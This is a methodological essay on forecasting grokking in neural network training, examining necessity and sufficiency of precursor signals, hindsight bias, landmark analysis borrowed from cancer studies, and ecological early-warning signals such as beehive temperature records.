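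Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs will grok. The same rule would raise the alarm in 40 of them, but also in 475 of the 950 that won't. Since only 40 of the 515 alarms would be right, an alarm raises the chance of grokking only from 5% to 7.8%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 50% to about 4.2% for half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 70 negative runs with no alarms.

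## How can a signal be necessary for a transition but not sufficient?

A signal with many false alarms can still be useful if it never misses a transition. If networks never grok without the signal, a run that never shows it won't grok, however unreliable the alarms are. Every run falls into one of four groups:

| | The event occurs | The event never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The signal appears** | Hit | False alarm |
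| **The signal doesn't appear** | Miss | Correct silence |

A signal is necessary if the event never occurs without it, and sufficient if the event always follows it. One miss therefore refutes necessity, and one false alarm refutes sufficiency. For a precursor signal, a signal that starts only after the event also counts as a miss. Xu's 12 arithmetic runs that grokked could have produced a miss but not a false alarm, so they test necessity but not sufficiency.

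The previous-token head is a signal that is necessary but not sufficient. An induction head can't work without one, but in Howe's second artificial language, previous-token heads also formed in all ten networks that had no chance to learn copying.

### What a necessary signal is good for

Suppose 20 of 100 runs will grok, and a signal appears in all 20 and in 40 of the other 80. An observer can write off the 40 silent runs. In the 60 runs with the signal, the chance of grokking rises only from 20% to 33%. With $b$ for the share of runs that have the transition, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance that a silent run will have the transition is

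$$\frac{(1-d)\,b}{(1-d)\,b + (1-f)(1-b)}$$

This is zero if $d$ is 1. If the signal misses 2 of the 20 grokking runs, the chance is 2 in 42, or about 5%.

During training, though, an observer knows only that the signal hasn't appeared yet. The absence of a necessary signal can rule out the transition only for a while. The shortest lead in Xu's 12 arithmetic runs was 600 steps. If that held for new runs, a network whose defect was still below its threshold at step 2,000 wouldn't grok before step 2,600, and a developer could put off an expensive test until then. On Dyck the shortest lead was 200 steps, or only one or two measurement intervals.

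Many necessary conditions are of little use for prediction because almost every run meets them. Memorisation always came before grokking in Sivasankar's study, but networks that never grok usually memorise their training data too. If a signal appeared in 79 of the 80 runs that won't grok, its absence would rule out only one of them.

Memorisation is also partly necessary by definition, because "grokking" usually means generalisation that comes after it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar delayed drop in test error in a model that never memorised anything. Networks can also learn the ability without a memorising phase. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether three particular bits out of 20 contain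 an odd number of 1s. Training and test accuracy both reached 99% within 100 steps.

### Defect growth in runs that never grok

The evidence against sufficiency is strong. Xu trained networks on two operations that they never learned to generalise, $a^2 + ab + b^2$ and $a^3 + ab$, both modulo 97. The commutator defect still grew to 30–50 times its early baseline. Training could run for up to 200,000 steps, roughly 70 times as long as the other four operations needed, so these runs didn't stop too soon.

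The onset rule requires the defect to reach ten times its baseline and an absolute floor of 20. Growth of 30 times meets the first requirement, and it meets the second if the baseline was above about 0.67. The defect grew much more in the runs that grokked, but that difference is visible only afterwards.

When Xu trained networks without weight decay on the four operations that normally grok, they showed comparable defect growth, and again nearly all of them failed to generalise. Xu suggests that weight decay is the missing condition. But defect growth and weight decay together are still not sufficient, because the networks trained on the two operations that never grokked had a weight decay of 1. The network must also be able to learn the operation from the half of the examples it sees, and the defect doesn't measure that.

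A more direct measure of curvature has the same problem. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on addition and multiplication at once and estimated the most negative curvature of the loss in any direction. It averaged about −63 with a weight decay of 1, −36 with 0.5 and −17 with 0.1, and all of those networks grokked. Without weight decay it averaged −50 and none of the networks grokked, so no cut-off on these averages would separate the networks that grokked from those that didn't.

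Xu concludes that negative curvature is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. It is not sufficient, and it is necessary only in the sense that memorisation is, because every group had negative curvature whether it grokked or not.

### Grokking runs without a detected onset

Some of the counts support necessity. Besides the 12 arithmetic runs, Xu reports that the defect's onset preceded grokking in all 42 multi-task conditions. However, 27 of these conditions come from nine networks that each learned three tasks, and each network has only one defect curve, so the 42 conditions cover only 24 networks. By the same calculation as for false alarms, zero misses in 24 networks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%.

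Some of those hits were also easy to get. In the two-task networks with a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the defect repeatedly rose to hundreds or thousands of times its baseline and then collapsed, while its running median stayed flat until just before grokking. The onset rule needs only one crossing, and a network that takes 98,000 steps to grok has many chances to produce one.

One SCAN network (seed 2024, learning rate 0.001) grokked without ever meeting the onset rule, which is a clear counterexample to the signal being necessary. Xu reports that the defect came first in 11 of 11 SCAN runs, but that count excludes this network, so it isn't a test of necessity.

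Of the other two seeds at this learning rate, seed 42 had its onset at step 800 and grokked at step 1,700. Seed 137 is absent from the table of runs that grokked, so it must be the one SCAN run of 13 that never did. The same reasoning identifies seed 137 at a learning rate of 0.003 as the Dyck run that never grokked. Unlike most controls, these two runs differ from runs that grokked only in their seed. Their defect curves would be better evidence about false alarms than those of the runs without weight decay, but Xu's tables of onsets omit both runs.

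The largest gap is in Xu's arithmetic learning-rate sweep, which had 72 runs, 12 at each of six learning rates. Only 43 had a detectable onset and entered the lead-time fit. In some of the other 29, the onset may have come at the same time as grokking or later, but those runs also count as misses because they gave no advance warning. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 40%, compared with 0 of 12 in the main experiment.

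The onset rule probably explains many of these misses, because at high learning rates the defect peaks at only about 20 to 60, close to the rule's absolute floor of 20. For example, a defect that rose from 0.6 to 18 would have grown thirtyfold, as much as in some of the operations that never grok, but it would have no onset because it stayed below the floor.

Fast grokking is another problem for the rule. At the highest learning rate, the networks grokked at around step 200. The rule takes its baseline from the first three measurements, so measuring every 100 steps would make the baseline period last until the network had grokked.

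Neither explanation covers every missing run. The four lower learning rates account for 48 of the 72 runs. Xu reports a lead at the next rate up, so the fit includes at least one run from that rate and at most 42 from the lower four. At least six slower runs are therefore missing, unless some of them hadn't grokked by the end of training.

A claim that a signal is necessary has to specify a fixed detection rule, because with a threshold of zero every run would meet it and any signal would be necessary. Under Xu's rule, the claim is false. The signal may well have been present where the rule failed to detect it, and a lower floor might recover some of the onsets, but it would also let more of the non-grokking runs through.

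A signal can also look necessary on one task but appear only after the transition on another. The query matrix helps an attention head choose where to attend. In the arithmetic and multi-task networks, one direction came to dominate this matrix before the networks generalised. Xu calls this change "a necessary precursor to generalization", but in Xu's Dyck and SCAN networks it happened after grokking.

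### Holding back the gradient

Counting misses shows whether a signal accompanies the event in ordinary training, but not whether the event depends on the signal. If the training program wrote a line to a log file before every accuracy test, that line would precede every transition, yet deleting it wouldn't affect any of them.

Xu tested dependence by holding back part of the gradient in networks that were learning the four arithmetic operations. An ordinary run first showed the main directions in which the attention weights moved, two for each of the network's eight attention matrices. Xu then trained the network again. From step 500 on, Xu split every gradient $g$ into a part $g_\parallel$ along those 16 directions and a remainder $g_\perp$, and replaced it with

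$$g_\parallel + (1-s)\, g_\perp$$

where $s$ is the strength of the suppression. At full strength ($s = 1$) only the 16 directions remain, and none of the 12 networks grokked. At $s = 0.75$ they all grokked, but 600 to 800 steps late, a delay of 20 to 25%.

The result at full strength isn't specific to those directions, because Xu also prevented grokking by projecting the gradient onto 16 random directions. Xu accepts that 16 directions are too few for a network with about 290,000 weights.

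The failure also has a simpler cause. Xu's 16 directions lie entirely within the attention matrices, so at full strength the gradient no longer updates any other part of the network. Weight decay still shrinks those other weights by a tenth of a percent per step, which reduces them to about 5% of their size within 3,000 steps. With those weights so small, the network wouldn't generalise whatever happened to its defect.

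The case for specificity therefore rests on the intermediate strengths, where the random projection changed the grokking step by fewer than 50 steps. Unfortunately, this control barely changes training at all. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the random projection amounts to multiplying the whole gradient by $1-s$. Xu's optimiser, AdamW, cancels a factor like that. Truong and colleagues give its update as

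$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes a quarter as large, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ both shrink to a quarter, and the update stays almost the same.

Xu's own projection leaves the main directions at full size, so it doesn't cancel in this way. At $s = 0.75$, it makes those directions count four times as much relative to everything else. The experiment shows that this reweighting delays grokking. A fairer control would give the same extra weight to 16 other directions that carry a similar share of the gradient. Xu also concludes that motion along the main directions is necessary, but the experiment never removes that motion.

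The multi-task results are harder to interpret. In a network that learned two tasks, Xu found that removing 1% of the remainder delayed grokking by 29%, and removing 7% tripled the time to grok, to about 42,500 steps. With 10, 15 or 25% removed, the network didn't grok within 50,000 steps, but with 50% removed, it grokked at about step 36,900.

Xu argues that strong suppression pushes training onto an alternative route. But Xu tested each strength on only one seed, and a run just a sixth slower than the 7% run would have counted as a failure. Elsewhere in the paper, suppression at a strength of 25% only delayed the transition in the same seed, to step 23,700. Until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds and longer runs, the apparent cut-off at 10% could be an accident.

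### Boosting the defect

Xu also tried to raise the defect in networks that were learning addition. Every 50 steps from step 500, Xu pushed the weights along the direction in which the two orders of updates disagree. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. Xu pushed other networks equally far in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, with no detectable difference between them.

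The 27 networks probably include three unmodified ones for comparison, since four push sizes, two kinds of direction and three seeds make 24. If so, only 12 networks were pushed in the kind of direction being tested.

Xu concludes from this result that a larger defect isn't sufficient for grokking, but these networks would have grokked anyway, so the experiment could only show whether the pushes made it happen sooner. A test of sufficiency would raise the defect in networks that otherwise never grok, such as those without weight decay. The ordinary runs in which the defect grew but the network didn't grok are much better evidence that a larger defect isn't sufficient.

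On the other two tasks, boosting sometimes did seem to help. This table gives the approximate steps at which Xu's networks grokked:

| Change to training | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| One large push along the direction of disagreement | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | 8,500 | About 40% sooner |
| Gradient projection | 28,500 | 4,500 |
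| Penalty on the remainder of the gradient | Did not grok | Delayed |

The push on Dyck is the most convincing of these. It cut the time to grokking by about 50%, and the network grokked sooner than any of the main experiment's three unmodified seeds, which took between 2,900 and 7,500 steps. The delay from projection is less convincing, because 4,500 steps is well within that range.

On SCAN, a large push stopped the network from grokking within the step limit. Xu says that noise made the network grok 32% sooner than the fastest unmodified network, but the published step counts are 8,500 with noise and 9,500 without, a difference of 11%. Unmodified networks at the same learning rate grokked by step 7,200 in the main experiment, so the noise may have had no effect.

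Xu concludes from all three tasks that suppression "delays or prevents" grokking and that this establishes necessity. But a delay doesn't establish necessity. The Dyck networks grokked under both kinds of suppression, so either the suppression was incomplete or the suppressed updates affect only the timing of grokking.

### The signal or the process behind it?

An experimenter can't change the commutator defect directly, because it is calculated from copies of the weights. They can only change the training and see whether the defect changes too. Pushing the weights along the direction of disagreement doesn't guarantee a larger defect afterwards. For the arithmetic experiment, Xu plots when and how often the networks grokked, which doesn't show whether the pushes raised the defect.

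The projection is even less selective. It holds back movement outside the 16 main directions, which affects the defect along with most of what the network is learning. Xu links the projection to the defect because the direction of disagreement lies almost entirely outside those 16, but so would almost any direction in a space of 290,000 dimensions. Sivasankar's withdrawn claim that synchronisation causes grokking had a similar problem.

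The total size of the weights is easier to control, because an experimenter can rescale them. Truong and colleagues measure it as the sum of the squared weights, which decreases between memorisation and grokking in their arithmetic networks. When they held this sum fixed after memorisation, none of three networks grokked, while all three unmodified networks did. Removing weight decay at the same point also prevented grokking in all three networks. They call the decrease in weight size necessary but not sufficient.

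They also tried to speed up grokking by shrinking all the weights by 10% at once. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. This is weak evidence against an effect. In their formula, the wait is proportional to $\log(V_{\text{mem}}/V_\star)$, where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of squared weights at memorisation and $V_\star$ is its value at grokking. With their estimates of about 11,900 and 2,500, the shrinkage should shorten the wait by about 14%, but they say they could rule out only changes of roughly 30% or more with three seeds.

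Holding the size of the weights fixed also limited how far they turned. The weights of the unmodified networks turned about 47 degrees between memorisation and grokking, whereas those of the frozen networks turned only 13 degrees. The frozen networks may have failed to grok because their weights couldn't shrink, because their weights barely turned, or, as Truong and colleagues argue, because grokking requires both shrinking and turning.

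## Why can runs that separate clearly afterwards look alike beforehand?

In Xu's arithmetic experiments, the commutator defect grew to at least 513 times its early baseline in every run on the four operations that grokked, and to at most 47 times on the two that never grokked. Any cut-off between those numbers would correctly sort all the finished runs.

Early in training, though, the two groups overlap. A defect that will eventually grow 513-fold first passes 10, 30 and 47 times its baseline, where it can look just like one that will stop there. Xu describes the separation as "only apparent retrospectively" and concludes that the defect doesn't predict which operations will generalise. Two other geometric measures didn't help, because one was almost exactly 1 in every run and the other was noisy and overlapped between the groups.

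A high cut-off might still be useful. An alarm set at 100 times the baseline would not have gone off in any run on the two failed operations. Its value would depend on when the other runs passed that level, which a maximum over the whole run doesn't show. The alarm would be a good one if they passed it 800 steps before test accuracy rose, but if they passed it during the rise, the accuracy curve would already have shown the transition. Xu's published lead times of 600 to 1,600 steps don't show when runs passed 100 times the baseline, because they come from a rule that requires only a tenfold rise and a defect above 20.

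The evidence for the separation is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because the outcome depended entirely on the operation. Four operations grokked at all six learning rates that Xu tried, and the other two never did. A quantity that is unrelated to grokking but differs for each operation would have a 1 in 15 chance of ranking the two that never grokked lowest.

### How hindsight enters

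A whole-run maximum can include measurements from after the event. Xu's runs, for example, continue past 90% test accuracy, the threshold used to date grokking. A quantity that jumps because the network has grokked would separate the groups perfectly but wouldn't help predict grokking. Test accuracy is the extreme case, with a maximum of at least 90% in every run that grokked and no more than 78% on the operations that didn't. Measurements from after the event probably also raised the ranking score of 0.93 that Wang and colleagues reported alongside a false-alarm rate of 0.50.

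Comparing runs of different lengths can also mislead, but unequal length can't explain why the groups separate in Xu's comparison. The failed runs had more time to rise, up to 200,000 steps, and still stayed below 48 times their baseline.

This is a bigger problem for Opus and Lu, who never made their planned comparison at matched training times. Of their 64 networks, 37 trained to the epoch limit, while all those they analysed stopped early. They can't make the comparison afterwards because the intermediate checkpoints it needs don't exist, although they had planned to save one every 500 epochs.

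With few runs, it is also easy to find a threshold that separates them by chance. Suppose three runs grok and three don't. A quantity unrelated to grokking has a 10% chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. A researcher who tries twenty such quantities, all independent, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then put the threshold in the gap between the groups.

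Hindsight can affect the labels as well as the signal. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks with a weight decay of 1 reached 99% test accuracy at about step 3,400 on average, and those with a weight decay of 2 at about step 1,500. The researchers put a cut-off between these groups, labelled the faster runs "early generalization", and left them out of the scores. This makes sense in a study of grokking, which by definition comes late, but an observer at step 1,000 doesn't know whether a run will generalise at step 1,500 and be excluded. Excluding runs by weight decay would avoid the problem, because it is known before training starts.

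Dropping ambiguous runs has a similar effect. A network that learns half the task may well have an intermediate signal, so excluding such networks makes the remaining groups look further apart. Removing runs in which the signal failed also makes the signal look more predictive than it is. Xu, for example, fitted the later lead-time laws only to runs with "valid lead times".

### Landmark analysis

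Medical researchers met this problem when they compared cancer patients whose tumours shrank during treatment with patients whose tumours didn't. Someone who died in the third week had little time to respond to treatment, so most early deaths were counted in the second group. Treatment could then appear to prolong the lives of those who responded even if the response made no difference. *Challenges of Guarantee-Time Bias* (Giobbie-Hurder, Gelber and Regan, 2013) traces the warning to a 1983 report by Anderson and colleagues. Studies of heart transplants had the same problem, because patients counted as transplant patients only if they survived until a donor became available.

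Landmark analysis removes this bias by choosing a fixed time, the landmark, and following only the patients still in the study at that time. It groups them by what has happened to them by then, keeps those groups fixed, and measures time from the landmark.

The correction can change the conclusion. In a breast cancer trial, Giobbie-Hurder and colleagues compared women whose periods stopped during the first 15 to 18 months of follow-up with women whose periods didn't. Among women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, the simple comparison gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning a 44% lower rate of relapse or other such events in those whose periods stopped. With a landmark at 18 months, the ratio was 1.38, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 2.57, so the apparent benefit disappeared. Among women whose tumours had the receptors, the ratio rose only from 0.45 to 0.61, and the benefit remained statistically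 significant.

The same procedure works for training runs:

1. Choose a step $s$ before looking at the signal.
2. Keep only the runs that are still training at $s$ and in which the event has not yet occurred.
3. Calculate the signal from measurements up to $s$. This applies to any baseline, smoothing or rescaling as well.
4. Record which of these runs have the event within a fixed number of steps after $s$. If a run stops before then without the event, its outcome is unknown.
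5. Measure how well the signal at $s$ separates the two outcomes.
6. Repeat for several values of $s$, and report how many runs remain at each.

Forecasters can't compare runs at the same fraction of the way to the event, instead of at the same step, because they don't know that fraction until the event has happened.

In this invented example of eight runs, four grok and the other four train for just as long without grokking. Each entry is the highest value the signal has reached so far, divided by the run's early baseline.

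| Invented run | Groks at step | By step 1,000 | By step 2,000 | By step 3,000 | By step 4,000 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,600 | 6 | 40 | left out | left out | 700 |
| B | 3,400 | 3 | 14 | 160 | left out | 900 |
| C | 4,100 | 9 | 26 | 45 | 300 | 620 |
| D | 5,000 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 48 | 1,100 |
| E | never | 5 | 18 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| F | never | 8 | 25 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| G | never | 2 | 11 | 17 | 25 | 28 |
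| H | never | 7 | 30 | 38 | 44 | 45 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |

The last row gives the AUROC as a count of pairs, each made up of one run that groks and one that doesn't. Over the whole run, the signal separates the two groups perfectly, and any threshold between 45 and 620 would work. At step 1,000 the signal does no better than guessing, and at step 2,000 it does barely better.

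By step 4,000 the signal again separates the runs perfectly, but two of the four grokking runs have already finished grokking, and run C will grok within 100 steps. The signal would give much warning only for run D, where its value of 48 is barely above run H's 44. Reporting only the whole-run figures would leave out both the timing and this narrow margin.

Real runs can look even worse beforehand, as with the blocked arithmetic networks of Howe, which seemed further along than the successful ones.

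Using several landmarks matters because the question being tested changes with the landmark. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of patients with a rare skin cancer, used landmarks at weeks 7 and 13. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* (2025) lists two drawbacks of landmark analysis: it discards everything that happened before the landmark, and its result applies only to patients who reached it. Similarly, a result from a landmark at step 3,000 of training doesn't apply to networks that grok before then.

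Giobbie-Hurder and colleagues also describe the extended Cox model, which keeps the early events. Applied to training, the model would compare each network's signal at the moment it groks with the signals, at that same moment, of all the networks that have not yet grokked. For the women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, this method gave a hazard ratio of 1.09, again with no sign of a benefit.

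### Collapses that happen by chance

Ecologists have looked for warning signals before lakes, fisheries and other ecosystems change abruptly. In theory, a system approaching a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Its measurements should then vary more (higher variance), and each should resemble the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation). Researchers have often tested this on historical records of systems that had already tipped. In *prosecutors fallacy*, a post in an online research notebook, Boettiger (2012) recalls suspecting that such records might over-represent systems that tipped by chance, and that this selection could produce false warnings.

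In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested the suspicion by simulating a population with two stable states, one of which was collapse. They held all the parameters constant, so the population never moved closer to a tipping point, but random fluctuations still caused 266 collapses. They report the number of simulations as both 20,000 and 1,000, so it isn't clear how rare the collapses were.

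They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window over the period before each collapse. They summarised the trend with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise gives a $\tau$ of 1, and a series with no trend gives about 0.

In the populations that collapsed, $\tau$ tended to be positive. Someone who had only those records would have seen the expected warning signs before collapses that happened purely by chance.

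The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. In ecology, the corresponding mistake is to treat the chance of a rising trend before a collapse as the chance of a collapse after a rising trend. We can estimate only the first of these from records of collapses. Similarly, from a collection of runs that all grokked, we can estimate how often a signal appears before grokking, but not how often grokking follows the signal.

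Another ecologist, Drake, responded that the bias might be good news, because it could help forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, disagreed. They simulated a quantity with only one stable state, at zero:

$$dX_t = -\alpha X_t\, dt + \sigma\, dB_t$$

The first term pulls $X$ back towards zero with strength $\alpha$, and the second adds random noise of size $\sigma$. With their values of $\alpha = 5$ and $\sigma = 3.5$, $X$ has a standard deviation of about 1.1. They selected the periods just before $X$ fell to −4 and found the same tendency for variance and autocorrelation to rise. This system has no second state to move into, so the trend can't be evidence of a coming transition.

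The excursion itself produces the trend. To reach −4, $X$ has to make an unusually long series of moves in one direction, which raises the autocorrelation. It also ends up unusually far from zero, which raises the variance.

Such excursions are rare but fast. The wait for one of size $L$ grows like $\exp(L^2/\sigma^2)$, while its duration grows only like $\log(L/\sigma)$. Doubling $L$ quadruples the exponent in the wait but adds only a constant to the duration. For nearly all of the wait, a system that is about to tip behaves just like one that isn't. Once a trend appears, the excursion is already under way, so any response must be equally fast. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, simulations with strong, constant noise likewise gave no consistent warning.

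Chance may also decide some training outcomes. To find out how much is still undecided at step $s$, a researcher could copy one checkpoint many times and continue training each copy with the data in a different order. If half the copies grok and half don't, no measurement of that checkpoint can predict a particular copy's outcome better than chance.

### False alarms before real tipping points

Warning signals can perform badly even when a system is approaching a tipping point. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted two models to each of three data sets, one of a stable system and one of a deteriorating system. They simulated each model 500 times and tried two warning rules. The first checks for a rising trend in variance. The second, a likelihood rule, compares how well the two models explain the data.

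| Data set | Data points | Stable systems with an alarm, at 90% detection: variance | The same: likelihood | Deteriorating systems detected, at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice record | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

The 49% and 55% that Boettiger and Hastings label a "fraction of false alarms" are the shares of stable systems that set off an alarm, not the shares of alarms that were wrong. The 49% figure would mean that about 35% of alarms were wrong if stable and deteriorating systems were equally common, and about 91% if only 5% of systems were deteriorating.

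The conditions were favourable because the simulated systems had the kind of tipping point that the warning rules assume. Even so, on the water flea and ice data the variance rule detected about 5% of deteriorating systems at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than guessing. The likelihood rule did much better on the ice record, which had the most data points.

### Ten beehives

Researchers who simulate a collapse or cause one in a laboratory know the outcome when they analyse the data. People who manage wild populations don't, as the discussion in *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used records of ten hives in northern Italy to test whether the warnings could distinguish colonies that would collapse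 from colonies that would survive.

In the original 2018 experiment, researchers treated five colonies against a parasitic mite and left five others untreated. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated ones survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Proverbio and colleagues calculated the warning indicators in an expanding window, to imitate an observer without future data.

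Variance and autocorrelation often rose, especially in the untreated hives, but similar trends appeared in healthy colonies. Someone who knew the outcome could have mistaken the rise for a warning. The AUROC was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation with daily average temperatures, and 0.53 and 0.38 with the 20-minute data. A falling mean temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66 in the two datasets. With only ten colonies, guessing would typically give a score about 0.19 away from 0.5, so none of these results is clearly different from chance.

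Proverbio and colleagues also turned the fall in mean temperature into an alarm. They chose the threshold that worked best on these same ten hives, and describe the exercise as mainly exploratory. From the alarm dates they publish, one can count how many colonies had raised an alarm by any given date:

| Temperature data | Alarm by | Colonies that collapsed | Colonies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
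| Daily averages | 1 October | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Daily averages | 15 October | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Daily averages | End of record | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Every 20 minutes | 1 October | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Every 20 minutes | 15 October | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Every 20 minutes | End of record | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

In the daily averages, counting alarms up to the end of the record would suggest that an alarm is a sign of survival. Counting only those raised by 1 October suggests the opposite. Most of the survivors' alarms came later in October or on 1 November, when hives were cooling anyway, so they are weak evidence of a colony's health. The 20-minute data show hardly any difference between survivors and other colonies on either October date.

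This is only a rough landmark analysis. One colony failed earlier than the others, and a strict analysis would exclude it from the date it collapsed onward, but the researchers didn't record that date. Without that colony, the 20-minute alarms on 1 October would be 2 of 3 against 4 of 6, which is the same proportion.

More data might help in principle. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony whose foraging bees die at a slowly increasing rate. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant warning, however often they sampled. With frequent sampling, the warning became significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years. An infested colony can collapse within one or two years.

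Even a clear separation between the hives would have been hard to interpret, for the same reason as in Xu's comparison of operations. The colonies that collapsed were almost the same ones that were infested, and the treated and untreated colonies stood 4 km apart, so an indicator could have separated the hives by responding to the mites or the site rather than to the approaching collapse. The best check is the untreated colony that survived. With daily averages, its alarm came on 31 October, about a month after the alarms in the two collapsing colonies that had one. With the 20-minute data, its alarm came on 20 September, before those in two of the four colonies that collapsed.

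## How is a signal scored as a forecast on new runs?

Forecasts of whether an event will occur and forecasts of when it will occur need different scores. For the first kind, researchers count hits, misses and false alarms over a set of runs that includes some with the event and some without. For the second, they measure how far off the predicted step was and how early the forecast came.

### Will the network grok at all?

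Training a network for tens of thousands of steps to find out whether it groks takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to predict grokking from the first 400 steps. They had noticed that the training loss tended to oscillate in networks that grokked. To measure the oscillation, they removed the slow trend from the early loss curve and calculated the energy of what was left, which is essentially its variance.

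The evidence is a pair of maps over the same grid of learning rates and weight decays, one showing the early oscillation and the other showing validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The maps look alike, but calculating a false-alarm rate requires a threshold, which a visual resemblance doesn't provide. The resemblance also doesn't show whether the oscillation improves on a prediction made from the learning rate and weight decay alone, which the experimenter knew before training started.

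Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve to predict the step at which a network generalises, based on the share of data used for training. They labelled a network as one that doesn't grok if it hadn't generalised within 1,000 steps after the predicted step, even if it would have grokked later.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports a more demanding test. A model fitted to 998 runs used measurements from epoch 1,000 to predict which of 50 new runs would learn the task and keep the ability. The new runs used weight decays that the first set didn't include. The pass mark, set before anyone looked at the outcomes, was an AUROC of 0.85. The model scored 0.799, so the paper calls its signals "correlational only".

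The same forecasts had a Brier score of 0.098. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. How good 0.098 is depends on how common success is. If half the runs succeed, a forecaster who gives every run a 50% chance scores 0.25. If 11% succeed, a forecaster who gives every run an 11% chance scores 0.098.

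Forecasts of this kind do much better when the runs have very different settings. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), a model using measurements from the first five epochs predicts which image-network training runs will fail, with an AUROC above 0.99. That is useful for abandoning bad settings early. But the study didn't repeat any setting with different seeds, so it can't show whether the early measurements would distinguish runs that differ only in their random seed.

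### The scoring rules

Howe tries to forecast the step at which the event occurs, run by run. The protocol has six parts:

1. Define the event by an absolute rule, such as a copying advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.
2. Let the forecaster see only the measurements made so far, and allow one alarm per run. Otherwise a signal that goes off repeatedly could get credit for whichever alarm was best timed.
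3. Measure the lead, scoring late alarms as zero and counting silence before an event as a miss.
4. Allow alarms in at most 5% of negative runs. Without this cap, a forecaster could get the longest possible lead by raising the alarm at step 1 in every run.
5. Choose the thresholds, and the best of any competing signals, on training runs only. Keep at least five negative runs in each part of the data.
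6. Report the rank correlation between alarm steps and event steps together with the lead.

The minimum of five negative runs was adopted after a cap based on a single one produced a meaningless rule. Five is still very few, because one false alarm in five is already a 20% rate, so a 5% cap allows none. Even five runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

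A median lead also needs an interval around it. When Wang and colleagues included late alarms, their median lead was 574 steps, but the 95% interval ran from −226 to 2,426, so the typical alarm could come after grokking.

### Equal rankings, unequal warnings

In Howe's 30 copying networks, the steps at which the previous-token alarm fired had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the steps at which the event occurred. The alarm's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event.

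The wait between the alarm and the event was also steady. It ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps, although the events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Adding 975 to each alarm step therefore gives a forecast that is off by at most 150 steps. The best single guess for all 30 networks, step 6,525, would be off by up to 875. In Sivasankar's experiments on synchronisation, by contrast, the wait usually varied more than the event step.

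The best rule based on training loss matched that correlation but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe found the rule's threshold, 2.077, by a search that used the outcomes of the runs, which a real forecaster would not have.

The loss rule detects the event instead of forecasting it. Training loss averages the network's errors over all the tokens it has to predict, and repeats are common in this artificial language. When a network starts to copy, it predicts the repeats better and its loss falls. The fall through 2.077 is therefore probably the beginning of copying. It happens earlier in networks that copy earlier, which is enough to produce a high rank correlation. Using the event step itself as the signal would give a correlation of exactly 1 with a lead of zero.

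The published steps are all multiples of 25, which suggests an evaluation every 25 steps. If so, the loss rule typically gave a warning two evaluations ahead. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, on which they would have tied, and reports this as a flaw in the plan.

The combined alarm did even better on timing in the second artificial language, where the previous-token head alone gave false alarms. It put all ten seeds in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

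### Putting an interval around the forecast

A forecast such as "step 6,500" is more useful with a range that should contain the event 90% of the time. The split-conformal method gets this range from the errors on past runs, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. The researcher sets aside $n$ calibration runs, forecasts each one and sorts the errors by size. For 90% coverage, the half-width of the interval is the $k$-th smallest error, where

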